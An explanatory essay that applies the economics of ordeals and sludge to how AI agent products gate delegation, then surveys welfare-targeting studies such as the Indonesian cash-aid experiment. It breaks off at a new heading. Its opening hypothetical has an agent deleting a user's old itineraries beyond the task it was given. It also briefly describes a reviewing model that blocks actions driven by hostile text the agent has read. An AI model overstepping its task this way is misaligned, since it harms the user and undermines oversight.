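# Friction as a Screening Device for Delegation to AI Agents

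## What does it mean to use friction to decide who may delegate to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Companies that offer agents must decide how much a user may delegate and what the user must do first. Most add some friction, such as a request for approval, a waiting list or a setting that is hard to find. Economists who study public benefits have a theory of when such friction selects the right people and when it merely keeps people out. With some care, we can apply the same theory to permission to use an agent.

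Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The agent searches the user's mail for the dates, compares flights, signs in to an airline's website, pays with a saved card and writes to the hotel about a late arrival. If it also has access to the user's files, it may delete some old itineraries to tidy up. The user probably thought about the payment at most, but these actions can go wrong in very different ways. If the agent books a ticket for the wrong week, the user loses a few hundred euros. If it pastes a confidential message into the note to the hotel, it hurts whoever wrote the message. That is an external harm, meaning expected damage from a delegated action that falls on people other than the user. Deleting the old itineraries is a small case of overreach, because it was never part of the task.

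Consumer products can now do most of this. OpenAI presented its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. They make travel arrangements, among other things, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Altman, the company's chief executive, compared handing them work to delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff. Meta launched a rival, Muse, the same month. Muse can use other apps to send emails and make payments, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026), and can also plan trips, according to Bell's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* (2026). Dots became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, as announced in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

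Delegation here means giving an agent authority to act without the user carrying out or approving each step. It comes in degrees. A user who approves every click hands over the work but almost no authority, while one who writes "book it if it's under 600 euros" lets the agent choose the flight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation is more than dividing up a task, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. The paper classifies tasks partly by whether they can be reversed, as drafting an email can and sending one can't. It calls for stricter limits on actions such as sending emails, deleting databases and executing trades. The errand in the Lisbon case includes both reversible and irreversible steps.

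### Four ways of giving permission

Products offer four main arrangements. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because it includes all four.

A permission prompt is a request that the user allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's Manual mode stops for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Meta's Muse needs a separate approval for every purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

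With a standing rule, the user decides in advance whether the agent may take a kind of action, must ask first, or may never take it. The Lisbon traveller could allow the agent to read mail, make it ask before paying and forbid it to delete anything. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action holds in every mode. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar choice for agents that office teams share, where users can require approval for sensitive steps such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. Rules for spending are less advanced. When ChatGPT Wallet launched in November, users still approved each purchase, though *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company's expectation that they will eventually pre-approve purchases by spending limit, category or time period.

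Under automated review, a model checks each action instead of the user and allows it, blocks it, or passes it up to the user. Claude Code calls this auto mode. A second model looks for actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety", but it is the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, so new users now start with a model reviewing actions that earlier users were repeatedly prompted to approve.

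In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts. Claude Code still prompts the user in a few cases, such as before dangerous deletion commands, but the user can turn the deletion prompt off too.

Some actions fall outside all four arrangements because OpenAI does not let the agent take them. A ChatGPT dot must hand control back to the user to change a password or transfer money, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's summary of OpenAI's help pages.

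Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes rather than combining these options. Either the user faced frequent prompts, or a model reviewed the actions and the user could see and control little of what it did. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. Its agent mode gave users no way to set a policy for the remote browser it operates. Products have since changed a little. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists both user-written Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

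### Friction, ordeals and sludge

Friction is any cost in time, effort, attention or delay that a person must bear before getting or doing something. A price in money is a different thing. The monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus also keeps people out, but OpenAI receives the fee, whereas nobody receives the ten minutes that a user spends hunting through menus. (The word has another use in this field: Tomašev and colleagues write of "cognitive friction" when an agent stops to question an ambiguous request. Here the cost falls on the person.)

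An ordeal is friction that gives the provider no direct benefit and is justified only by whom it deters. Suppose a city gives away winter coats. If anyone can have one for the asking, some coats go to people who already have plenty. If the city makes everyone queue for an hour, many of those people will stay at home, so more of the coats reach people who are cold, even though the hour itself produces nothing. But the queue can also deter people who need coats. A parent working two jobs may need one badly and have no hour to spare, while a comfortable pensioner has all morning. Friction is sludge when it is excessive or unjustified, so that it shuts people out or wastes their time without a matching gain. Telling an ordeal that works from sludge requires knowing who gave up, which nobody can learn just by looking at the queue.

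Take-up is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, and targeting is how well the people who receive it match the people the provider meant to reach. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a city offers free coats, and 100 people need one and 100 do not. With no queue, 80 of the needy and 40 of the others collect a coat, so take-up is 80 percent and two thirds of the coats go to people in need. With an hour-long queue, 50 of the needy and 10 of the others collect one. Targeting improves, since five sixths of the coats go to people in need, but take-up falls to 50 percent and 30 more people in need have no coat. Whether the queue was a good idea depends on how much the city cares about those 30 people, how much it saved by handing out 60 coats instead of 120, and the 60 hours that recipients spent in line.

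No law or office defines who is "eligible" to delegate to an AI agent, which complicates using friction as a screen. A provider might want to keep out people who would gain little from an agent, people who misjudge what they would gain, or people whose agents would harm others, and these may be different people. Low use of a feature is also weak evidence that friction is deterring people. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. These people would avoid an agent even if using it involved no friction.

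Few of the steps in current products are pure ordeals, either. According to Steele, ChatGPT Wallet has the user confirm a purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The scan takes a moment, but it also gives OpenAI evidence that the account holder is the one approving. A test of whether the user understands the risks would also provide information. Steps like these can be worth having even if they deter nobody, so the case for them does not rest on the theory of ordeals. That theory matters most when the effort itself is supposed to screen users, as when a company makes a risky setting tedious to reach in the hope that only serious users will bother.

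### Three jobs that friction can do

People who defend a permission step may have different purposes in mind. One is to select users, so that some people delegate and others do not. Another is to select actions, so that the agent, for example, pays for a flight but leaves the user's files alone. A third is to make users stop and think, which may change what they decide even if the step does not keep them out.

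A step can do one of these jobs and fail at the others. Suppose the travel agent has a setting that lets it delete files without asking, and the user can turn it on only by editing a configuration file. This selects users for technical confidence, which may or may not go with caution, because most people who have never seen a configuration file will give up. It doesn't select actions, because once the setting is on, the agent can delete the only copy of a tax return as freely as a duplicate itinerary. The user may have thought for a minute when changing the setting, but that was months before the tax return was at stake.

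If a prompt before each deletion replaced the setting, it would do little to select users, because hardly any user would find a click too hard. It could select actions, because the user sees the file's name and can refuse, but only if the user reads it. Michael and Roesner note from earlier research on permissions that users often grant more than they should when prompts overwhelm them. Attention to a prompt tends to decline as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. A ten-second countdown before each deletion would also do little to select users, because anyone can sit through it. It would give users time to reconsider, but that doesn't help a user who looks away until it ends.

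### Entry gates and permission prompts

Much depends on when the user encounters the friction. An entry gate is friction that a user encounters once, before delegating at all or at a higher level, while a permission prompt recurs with each action. According to *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026), Meta was reportedly going to use a gate before Muse's launch, admitting testers through a waitlist and invite codes. Claude Code has a gate for bypass mode, which appears among the options a user can switch between during a session only if the user has first enabled it with a setting or a start-up command, one of which contains the word "dangerously". ChatGPT Wallet has both kinds of friction, since the user adds a card once and then approves each purchase.

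The same screen can be a permission prompt or a gate, depending on what follows. When a dot wants to sign in to a website with a saved password, it asks the user, which looks like a permission prompt. But the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, as Xcelcor points out, so the user has in effect passed a small gate, and one approval covers every later visit in that period. The dot should still ask before making a payment or a booking.

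Gates and prompts also burden different people. Suppose a gate takes 20 minutes and each prompt takes five seconds. The gate adds six seconds per action for someone who will have the agent take 200 actions, but four minutes per action for someone who wants only five, so the occasional user is the one likely to give up. Prompts take up 25 seconds of the occasional user's time in total and nearly 17 minutes of the heavy user's, which gives the heavy user a reason to look for a way to turn them off. Claude Code users can sometimes do this in one step, because when auto mode is available, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode.

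A gate also comes before anyone knows what the user will ask the agent to do, so at best it can admit people who will generally delegate well. A prompt appears once the action is known, so it can in principle separate the right flight from the wrong one, but it interrupts the user every time.

Anyone adding friction has to ask whom or what it keeps out, and whether that justifies the burden on everyone else. That burden also falls on careful travellers, who would have chosen the right flight anyway but must wait, click and confirm along with the careless ones.

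Economists developed the theory of ordeals for public benefits, where a government knows roughly whom it wants to reach and researchers can check who claimed the benefits. Its application to agent permissions has had little direct testing. Research on permission systems has mostly addressed other questions. The survey by Michael and Roesner, for example, covers how users state their wishes and how software turns them into enforceable policies, but does not establish which users would be turned away by a step that takes extra effort.

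## When does a cost imposed on everyone select the right people?

A government that gives something away usually can't tell who needs it most. It can check an applicant's reported income, but not how much pain a bad back causes or how much cash the applicant earns on the side. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that such a government should often restrict what recipients may do, even if this burdens them somewhat.

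Their main example has a low earner, whom the government wants to help, and a high earner, who pays for the help. If the transfer is generous enough, the high earner will cut back on work and pose as a low earner. When recipients can earn as much as they like, the government can pay at most 1.25 before the high earner is tempted. If it caps recipients' earnings at 3.6, below the roughly 4.2 the low earner would otherwise choose, it can pay 1.575, and the low earner ends up better off despite the cap. The cap hardly hurts the low earner, who is already close to the hours they would choose, but a high earner posing as a low earner would have to work far less than they want. Only about a tenth of the improvement in total utility comes from the cap, and the rest comes from the transfer.

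An ordeal is harder to justify than a cap on earnings. A slight change in someone's working hours barely affects their welfare, while the first minute in a queue is about as burdensome as the tenth. An ordeal can still be worth imposing if some people want the benefit much more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two eligible people, one who would get 100 units of utility from a benefit and one who would get 10. If the trouble of claiming it takes away 11 units, only the first will apply. They suggest that the tedious procedures in many welfare programs may sort applicants this way.

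Nichols and Zeckhauser add that an ordeal selects people better if it is lighter for those who would gain more. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, would pay for the care of a girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and home care cost less. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser did not object to the exception, but they thought the rule might make sense on average. Most very sick people want to be in hospital anyway, so the rule is no burden to them, while people with milder complaints would have to leave home to have their care paid for.

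### Two types and one ordeal

Finkelstein (2025), in the MIT lecture notes *Redistribution*, credits Charlie Rafkin with a short algebraic version of the argument. The government wants a benefit to reach an intended type of person, I, but an unintended type, U, can also claim it. The two types make up shares s_I and s_U of the population, where s_I + s_U = 1. The benefit is worth u_I to an intended person and u_U to an unintended person, and each recipient costs the public B. Suppose that u_I > B > u_U. The government would then like to pay only the intended type, but it can't tell the two types apart.

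What it can do is impose an ordeal of size c, such as c hours in a queue. The two types may feel the same hour differently, so each has a sensitivity β. The queue costs an intended person β_I·c and an unintended person β_U·c. People claim the benefit if it is worth more to them than the queue costs them, so the shortest queue that keeps the unintended type at home is

c* = u_U / β_U

At exactly this length, an unintended person is indifferent between queuing and staying home, and we can assume they stay home. A shorter queue is pure waste, because everyone still comes and has to wait. A longer queue is also wasteful, because it burdens the intended people more without deterring any more unintended ones.

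Welfare here means what recipients gain, minus the trouble they go to, minus the public cost. With no ordeal everyone claims, and welfare is

s_I·u_I + s_U·u_U − B

With the ordeal set at c*, only the intended type claims. Each of them gains u_I, loses β_I·c* in the queue and costs the public B. Putting in the value of c* gives

s_I·(u_I − (β_I/β_U)·u_U − B)

If the two types are equally common and each recipient costs 60, then using Nichols and Zeckhauser's values of 100 and 10, welfare without an ordeal is 50 + 5 − 60 = −5, so the program's costs exceed its benefits. With the ordeal, the result depends on how burdensome the queue is for the intended type compared with the unintended type.

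| Sensitivity of the intended type relative to the unintended (β_I/β_U) | Cost of the queue to each intended person | Welfare with the ordeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | −5 |

When both types feel the queue equally, the ordeal raises welfare from −5 to 15. It saves 30 in public money, because half the population no longer draws a benefit that costs 60. Against this, the unintended type loses 5 by going without, and the intended type loses 5 in the queue. (A government that could see who was who would skip the queue and reach 20.)

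If the intended type feels the queue four times as strongly, its loss grows from 5 to 20 and welfare is the same as with no program. At five times, welfare falls to −5, the same as giving the benefit to everyone. Between four and five times, the queue is better than free access, but closing the program is better than either. Above ten times, any queue long enough to deter the unintended type also deters the intended type, and a slightly shorter queue deters only the intended type.

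Whether an ordeal helps also depends on how many people are of the intended type and how much the unintended type wants the benefit. Suppose both types feel the queue equally, but 90 percent of the population is of the intended type. Free access now gives welfare of 90 + 1 − 60 = 31, while the ordeal gives 27, because nine people stand in line for every one it keeps away. With these values, the ordeal lowers welfare whenever more than five sixths of the population is of the intended type. It also lowers welfare if the shares are equal but the benefit is worth 40 to an unintended person instead of 10. The queue must then impose a burden of 40 to deter them, which leaves welfare at 0, compared with 10 under free access. Ordeals therefore work best against people who don't much want something but would take it if it were free.

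Some people reject screening by ordeal altogether. If the government wants to pay everyone who meets the eligibility rules, there is no unintended type among the eligible, and any ordeal is a burden to remove. Finkelstein attributes this view to Herd and Moynihan's work on administrative burden. Others think that eligibility rules are crude, and that a government with a fixed budget can do more good by reaching the neediest of the eligible. The two sides disagree mostly about whether s_U is zero.

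The model also simplifies real populations. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that examples with two people probably overstate the gains, because real people vary continuously and any workable restriction will admit some of the wrong people and exclude some of the right ones. The model also gives every recipient the same cost B, and Finkelstein points to newer work by Shepard and Wagner that lets costs differ.

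### When the paperwork costs the needy more

Nichols and Zeckhauser assumed that hassle would weigh most on people who are better off, because a well-paid worker gives up more pay by spending a morning at a benefits office. But Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that the person who loses more money may not lose more utility. An hour might cost a lawyer 100 euros and a cleaner 12, yet the cleaner may miss the 12 euros more. On this point alone, we can't predict from theory whether an ordeal will deter richer or poorer people more.

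A further objection is that an ordeal may demand attention that poor people have less of to spare. In *A Behavioral Economics View of Poverty*, Bertrand, Mullainathan and Shafir (2004) set out an alternative to the view of the poor as careful calculators. They argue that poor people have the same weaknesses and biases as everyone else, but poverty leaves them narrow margins for error, so the same behaviour can lead to worse outcomes. For example, a late fee for a forgotten form may cause someone without savings to miss the rent. Mullainathan and Shafir later described poverty as a tax on "bandwidth", or mental resources. In the World Bank's summary, people who must constantly make hard choices about debts or their children's safety have less attention left for other demanding tasks.

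A benefit application is one of those demanding tasks. Finkelstein's notes give the example of a 36-page food stamp application with confusing questions. If scarcity works as Mullainathan and Shafir describe, the people the program is for find that form hardest, so β_I is much larger than β_U and this case falls near or past the bottom of the table above. Finkelstein calls the direct evidence on scarcity limited, but she cites an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which workers became more productive after researchers paid them earlier. This suggests that money worries had been taking up some of their attention. Field studies of who gives up on applications have found mixed results.

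Deshpande and Li, in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that an ordeal can backfire even when everyone is rational. The model in the appendix to their study of American disability benefits has two types of people, those who can work and those who cannot. Each person compares the benefit, minus the cost of applying, with what they would get from working. People also differ in how much they like working, and Deshpande and Li assume that this taste is spread evenly over some range. If applying becomes more costly for one type, the share of that type who apply falls by the increase in cost divided by the width of the range.

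Suppose the range is 100 units wide. A longer queue imposes a burden of 20 units on able people, because their time is worth more, and 10 on the people the program is for. Applications then fall by 20 percentage points among the able and 10 among the intended recipients, so targeting improves, as Nichols and Zeckhauser expected. If a complicated form replaces the queue and imposes a burden of 10 units on able people and 20 on the intended recipients, applications fall more among the intended recipients, so targeting worsens. This happens even though the benefit is the same and everyone still weighs it correctly against the burden, because the ordeal now takes mental effort instead of time.

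"More friction" is therefore too vague a policy to evaluate. An hour in line may deter different people than an hour of paperwork. Many procedures include both, so their overall effect depends on which part makes people give up.

An ordeal can also screen out people in the middle of the health range. In another model in the same appendix, people in very poor health have a lot to gain from applying for disability benefits, since they will probably qualify and can earn little by working. People in fairly good health are less likely to qualify, but those who consider applying tend to have few skills and low wages, so they may also have a lot to gain. People in between can have less to gain than either group, so they may be the ones who drop out when applying becomes harder. Targeting then improves only if they were less likely to qualify than the average applicant.

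### People who misjudge what they would get

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what the benefit is worth to them. The standard theory's case for deterring marginal applicants, those just on the edge of applying, depends on this assumption. If a marginal applicant judges correctly, the benefit is worth exactly as much to them as the trouble of getting it. A little more trouble makes them give up, and they lose nothing by it, while the public saves B.

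Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, allow for misperception, a gap between what a person expects to gain from a choice and what it is really worth to them. In their model, a person who would receive a benefit of B acts as if it were (1 + ε)·B. The person is right if ε is zero and underrates the benefit if ε is negative, perhaps because they expect the office to reject them. The difference between the utility the person would really have as a recipient and the utility they expect is written μ.

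For example, two pensioners are deciding whether to apply for a benefit that costs the public 60 per recipient. Applying takes 20 units of trouble. The benefit is worth 20 to the first pensioner, who knows this. It is worth 100 to the second, who believes it is worth 20, so ε is −0.8 and μ is 80. Both are on the edge of applying, and if the form gets one page longer, both give up, so a count of applications would not distinguish them. The first loses nothing, and the public saves 60. The second loses a benefit worth 100 and avoids only 20 of trouble, a loss of 80. The public again saves 60, which leaves a net loss of 20.

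In this simple setting, deterring a marginal applicant does net harm whenever μ is larger than B. Smaller mistakes reduce the gain but don't turn it into a loss. The term can also have the opposite sign. A person who expects 20 from something worth only 5 to them is better off if the form deters them, and the public also saves its 60. In the standard theory, friction can never benefit the person it deters, because nobody makes mistakes.

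Misperception also changes why targeting matters. If everyone judges the benefit correctly, replacing a well-off marginal applicant with a poor one doesn't affect the welfare of either, since both are indifferent about applying. In the standard model, the swap helps only because the better-off applicant cuts their earnings by more to qualify, and so costs the public more in lost tax. If people underrate the benefit, who gets through also matters to the applicants themselves. An error worth the same amount of money reduces a poor person's utility more than a rich person's. So if poor people underrate the benefit at least as badly as richer people do, an ordeal that deters them instead of richer people does extra harm.

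Finkelstein and Notowidigdo concluded that needier people underestimate the benefit of applying more than others do, but this follows partly from their method, as Finkelstein acknowledges. They calibrated their model with an experiment on older Americans who were probably eligible for food assistance but had not enrolled. Finkelstein reports that if these people had judged the benefit correctly, only an implausibly large burden beyond the time it took to apply, worth perhaps $3,000, would explain why they didn't. Misperception is the more believable explanation. Needier people qualify for larger benefits, so in the model their failure to apply implies a larger mistake.

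Better evidence comes from a study by Handel and colleagues, cited by Finkelstein, of health insurance choices in the Netherlands. About half the population would do better with a high deductible, but only about 10 percent choose one. People with higher incomes, more education or training in a quantitative field chose noticeably better. This is consistent with the worry about ordeals, although picking a deductible differs from deciding whether to apply for help.

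### How much is left for those who get through

*Comparison of Screening Devices* (Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour, 2024) shows that a provider that has decided to use an ordeal can make a serious mistake by choosing the one that best separates the right people from the wrong ones.

In Yang and colleagues' example, the government can give one dollar each to two thirds of the population. A third of the people are poor, a third middle class and a third rich. The government values a dollar's worth of gain at 3 for a poor person, 1 for a middle-class person and 0 for a rich person. It can use either of two ordeals, and it makes the one it picks just hard enough that one group stays away. The comparison below substitutes numbers for the small quantity that they leave as a symbol.

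| | Effort cost to the poor | Effort cost to the middle class | Effort cost to the rich | Who gets the dollar | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordeal A | $0.94 | $0.97 | $1.00 | poor and middle class | 0.07 |
| Ordeal B | $0.015 | $1.00 | $0.50 | poor and rich | 0.985 |

Ordeal A targets perfectly but is nearly worthless, because poor people spend 94 cents' worth of effort to get a dollar. Ordeal B gives a third of the population money the government would rather they didn't have, but the poor keep almost the whole dollar. A lottery with no ordeal would score 0.89, far better than Ordeal A.

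Yang and colleagues separate targeting effectiveness from rent provision, which is how much benefit recipients have left after subtracting the burden of the ordeal. The same distinction applies to the two-type model. Every ordeal in that table sorted people perfectly, and welfare fell from 17.5 to −5 only because the intended type had less and less benefit left.

The share of a benefit that recipients keep depends on the ratio between people's costs. Suppose the benefit is money, and each visit to an office costs a poor person 3 and a rich person 6. If the government requires just enough visits to keep the rich away, the poor spend half of what they receive. Doubling everyone's cost doesn't change that share, because half as many visits are then enough to keep the rich away. But suppose 2 of each person's cost was a fee paid to a third party, and the government abolishes it. The costs fall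 to 1 and 4, and once the government requires enough visits to keep the rich away again, the poor spend only a quarter of what they receive. Now suppose the costs are still 3 and 6, but people can hire a stand-in for 4 a visit. The rich will do so and the poor won't, so the costs become 3 and 4. The government must then require more visits to keep the rich away, and the poor spend three quarters of what they receive, even though each visit still costs them 3.

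Oddly, comfortable chairs in the waiting room tend to lower welfare if the people who appreciate them are no needier than anyone else, and so does a second ordeal whose burden is unrelated to need. The chairs have this effect because the provider in the model has a fixed amount to give away and makes the ordeal harder until demand matches it. If waiting becomes more pleasant, people have to wait longer. A provider with no limit on places has no reason to lengthen the wait, so the chairs would benefit everyone who sits in them.

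The theory suggests that a provider could vary the length of the wait and measure how many people leave. If a slightly longer wait drives away a large share of them, their costs of waiting vary little relative to what they stand to gain, and those who stay probably gain little after accounting for the wait. If numbers fall slowly, these costs vary widely and many recipients still gain a lot. Yang and colleagues compare this to estimating how demand responds to a price. Because the method doesn't identify who leaves, the provider also needs some measure of need among those who stay.

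They also compare ordeals with prices, which have the advantage that whoever collects the money can hand it back, for example as an equal payment to everyone. Even so, either can be the better choice. A price is useless for giving away money, and it works badly when the people who want the good most are also the ones the government most wants to help, because they end up paying the most. It works well when the people who want the good most are well off and some of the proceeds go to people who are not.

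### Standing in line and waiting for months

Waiting, the standard example of an ordeal, can mean two different things. A person who queues outside an office from five in the morning loses some sleep but gets the full benefit of the appointment. A waiting list leaves people free to go about their lives, but they get the appointment three months late. Tokarski (2025), in *Screening with damages and ordeals*, calls only the first an ordeal, because its burden is separate from what the good is worth to the person. He calls the second a damage, a reduction in the good itself, which hurts people in proportion to how much they value it. In his example of affordable housing, a family loses a month of living in the flat for each month on the list, and the more they need the flat, the more that month is worth to them.

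If people differ only in how much they value one scarce good, Tokarski proves that damages are never the better choice. Suppose three patients want a specialist's two appointments, which they value at 100, 60 and 40. Each could instead see a general practitioner, which is worth 20 to any of them. To get the last patient to choose the general practitioner, the clinic could make patients queue, which lowers the value of an appointment by 20 for each of them. The other two are then left with 80 and 40. The clinic could instead delay appointments until they are worth half as much. This deters the same patient, since half of 40 is 20, but leaves the others with only 50 and 30. The delay does the most harm to the patient who values the appointment most, whom the clinic wasn't trying to deter.

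The result changes when there are two scarce goods and people differ in how much they value each. The provider then has to steer people between the goods as well as keep some out. An ordeal sorts people by the difference between how much they value the two goods, while damaging a good sorts them by the ratio.

| Family | Value of the motorway flat | Value of a park flat | What they keep if park flats carry an ordeal of 50 | What they keep if park flats lose half their value |
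|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 5 | 56 | 6 | 28 |
| Bram's | 45 | 96 | 46 | 48 |
| Carla's | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Either method is just enough to make Carla's family take the motorway flat, so the flats go to the same families. But the ordeal uses up nearly everything that Anna's and Bram's families gain from living by the park, because it has to be large enough to put off Carla's family, who value both kinds of flat highly. Delaying the park flats until they are worth half as much leaves Anna's family with far more, since they still get 28, compared with 5 by the motorway.

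In a revised version of the work, Tokarski shows that damages are more likely to help when people who value one good highly tend to value the other highly too, as in this example. That may be true of housing projects in the same area, where the neediest households would be glad of any unit. When people who value one good highly tend to place a low value on the other, ordeals or payments alone are likely to be best. People who want a driving licence appointment near home usually don't want one across town, so popular offices should use booking fees or walk-in queues instead of long waiting lists.

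Tokarski also suggests that food assistance programs should drop their restrictions on what recipients can buy, which do the most harm to the most dependent households, and make application or recertification stricter instead. This advice comes from a model that assumes applying is equally burdensome for everyone. In an extension that relaxes this assumption, he finds that similar conditions determine when damages such as purchase restrictions help, once he adjusts for how burdensome each person finds the ordeal. But if Mullainathan and Shafir are right about who struggles with paperwork, that adjustment could matter a great deal, since a household that gives up on a 36-page form would have been better off with the restricted voucher.

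## Whom have application hassles screened out in practice?

In theory, a hassle could turn away either the needy or the better-off, so researchers have studied what happens in practice. The most informative studies examine a procedure that became harder or easier for some people but not for others, and compare the people deterred by the extra hassle with those who completed the procedure regardless. The hassle improved targeting if the people it deterred were less needy than the rest.

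Researchers can't observe need directly, so they use measures such as a household's spending, the size of the benefit it qualifies for or how ill its members are. These measures don't always match. For example, someone with a moderate back injury and no savings may need a disability benefit more than a wealthy person with a worse injury.

### Having to apply for cash in Indonesia

An Indonesian experiment provides the best evidence that a small ordeal can improve targeting. The government's PKH program paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years if they included a pregnant woman or children. Officials couldn't see how much a family spent, so they used a formula to predict it from about 30 questions on things that were easy to check, such as the type of roof and whether the family had a motorbike. The formula made many mistakes. Even the poorest families rarely had more than a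 40 percent chance of passing, while some families that spent twice the cutoff had a 5 to 10 percent chance.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Targeting*, worked with the government to compare two ways of enrolling people in a cash aid program, randomly assigning 400 villages to one or the other. In half of the villages, officials followed their usual procedure of listing households that were probably poor, interviewing them at home and automatically enrolling those that passed. In the other half, anyone who wanted the money had to go to a registration site, wait in line and answer the same questions. Officials then visited most of those who seemed to qualify to check their answers. Applying cost a household about $1.70 on average in travel expenses and lost time.

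Poorer families were much more likely to apply. At the 5th percentile of spending, 61 percent applied, compared with 39 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the 95th percentile. As a result, more of the money went to the very poor.

| | Automatic enrolment | Households had to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the poorest 5 percent who received the benefit | 7% | 16% |
| Share of the richer half who received the benefit | 2.5% | 1% |
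| Cost to households in 200 villages | about $9,000 | about $70,000 |
| Total cost of choosing recipients in 200 villages | about $120,000 | about $240,000 |

Recipients in the application villages spent 21 percent less per person than those in the other villages. Among villages in the same area, the gap was only 11 percent and could have been due to chance, but in a larger sample of recipients it was 18 to 19 percent.

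Poor families whom officials had left off their lists could now apply, and most better-off families who might have passed the test by mistake did not. About four in ten of the poorest families also did not apply, but the usual procedure had overlooked even more of them. The researchers estimated that if officials had tested every household in the village, they would have missed about as many eligible families as the application process did and given money to almost twice as many ineligible ones.

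Choosing recipients in the application villages cost about 3 percent of what those recipients would receive over six years. Households bore about a third of that cost, and most of their share fell on people who applied and got nothing.

### Why a longer trip didn't help

To test whether a longer trip selects applicants better than a short one, the researchers randomly varied the distance to the registration site, which averaged 0.27 kilometres in some villages and 1.88 in others. The nearer sites drew about 15 percent more applicants. Rich and poor families seemed to respond about equally, though the researchers could have missed a modest difference. In some villages they also required both spouses to appear, which didn't reduce applications. More than a quarter of the applicants there brought a letter excusing the absent spouse, which the government allowed so that families with a migrant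 worker could still apply.

The longer trip did not improve screening because most of the selection came from people's expectations about the asset test. A family with a 40 percent chance of passing can expect $52 in the first year alone for $1.70 of trouble, while a family with a 1 percent chance can expect only $1.30 and has little reason to apply. By this arithmetic, doubling the trouble to $3.40 would deter only families with a chance between about 1.3 and 2.6 percent, since those with worse odds would already have stayed at home. In practice the extra distance deterred more people than that, presumably for reasons such as a sick child or a bad road, which had little to do with how poor they were.

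Alatas and colleagues checked this explanation with a model of the decision to apply. When they gave every family in the model the same chance of passing, about 80 percent of the selection disappeared. The other 20 percent came from the mechanism Nichols and Zeckhauser described, in which applying is a greater burden for richer people. So the application worked mainly because a test came after it and better-off families expected to fail. The same hassle without a test would have sorted people much less.

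The model also suggests that the kind of hassle matters more than the amount. Another six kilometres of travel would hardly have improved selection. It would have cost families only about 70 cents, because almost everyone takes motor transport over such distances. A queue six times as long would have worked better, since an hour is worth more to high earners. Applications would have fallen by about 30 percent among families above the poverty line and about 10 percent among those below it. But people would have had to wait more than 17 hours. Even in a pilot with shorter waits, villagers gave each other queue numbers and went home until their turn came.

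Doubt about passing an eligibility test can also deter people who would pass it. Finkelstein describes an experiment in which the University of Michigan promised four years of free tuition to some high-achieving students from low-income families if they applied and got in. About 90 percent of such students would have received free tuition without the promise. Even so, 68 percent of students with the promise applied, compared with 26 percent of those without it. In a second experiment, 63 percent of students with the promise applied, compared with 43 percent of those told only that tuition was free for students who met the university's income rules and 35 percent of those who heard neither message.

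The Indonesian families could better judge their odds of qualifying. Officials had run similar tests in their villages in 2005 and 2008, and facilitators held meetings before registration to explain that the program was for the very poor. An uncertain test deters the people it is meant to deter only if they can roughly predict their results.

### Who signs up for American benefits

In the United States, people who claim benefits tend to be needier than their current incomes suggest. Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas (2023) studied eight programs, including food stamps, school meals and housing assistance, using a survey that followed families from 1997 to 2019 and recorded both income and consumption. Finkelstein reports that recipients of a program ranked about 15 percentiles lower in consumption than non-recipients with similar incomes. The difference was roughly $7,500 to $14,000 per person per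 year.

Suppose two people each earned $15,000 this year. One has never earned much more, while the other is between well-paid jobs and living on savings. A government that looks only at this year's income would treat them alike, but the first is more likely to claim benefits.

Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas compared the actual programs with automatic payments that would give the same amount to each income group. The actual programs gave 50 to 75 percent more to the people poorest in consumption or lifetime income than the automatic payments would have. They valued this advantage at about six cents per dollar transferred, which was generally more than the ordeals cost society.

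This is a good argument against replacing applications with automatic payments based on current income. It is much less helpful for judging whether a particular hassle is useful, because it rests on a comparison between everyone who enrols and everyone who doesn't. To judge a longer form, we would need to know who gives up because of the extra pages. In Indonesia, people who applied were much poorer on average than people who didn't, but applicants who faced the longer trip were no poorer on average than those who faced the shorter one.

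### Small obstacles that turn many people away

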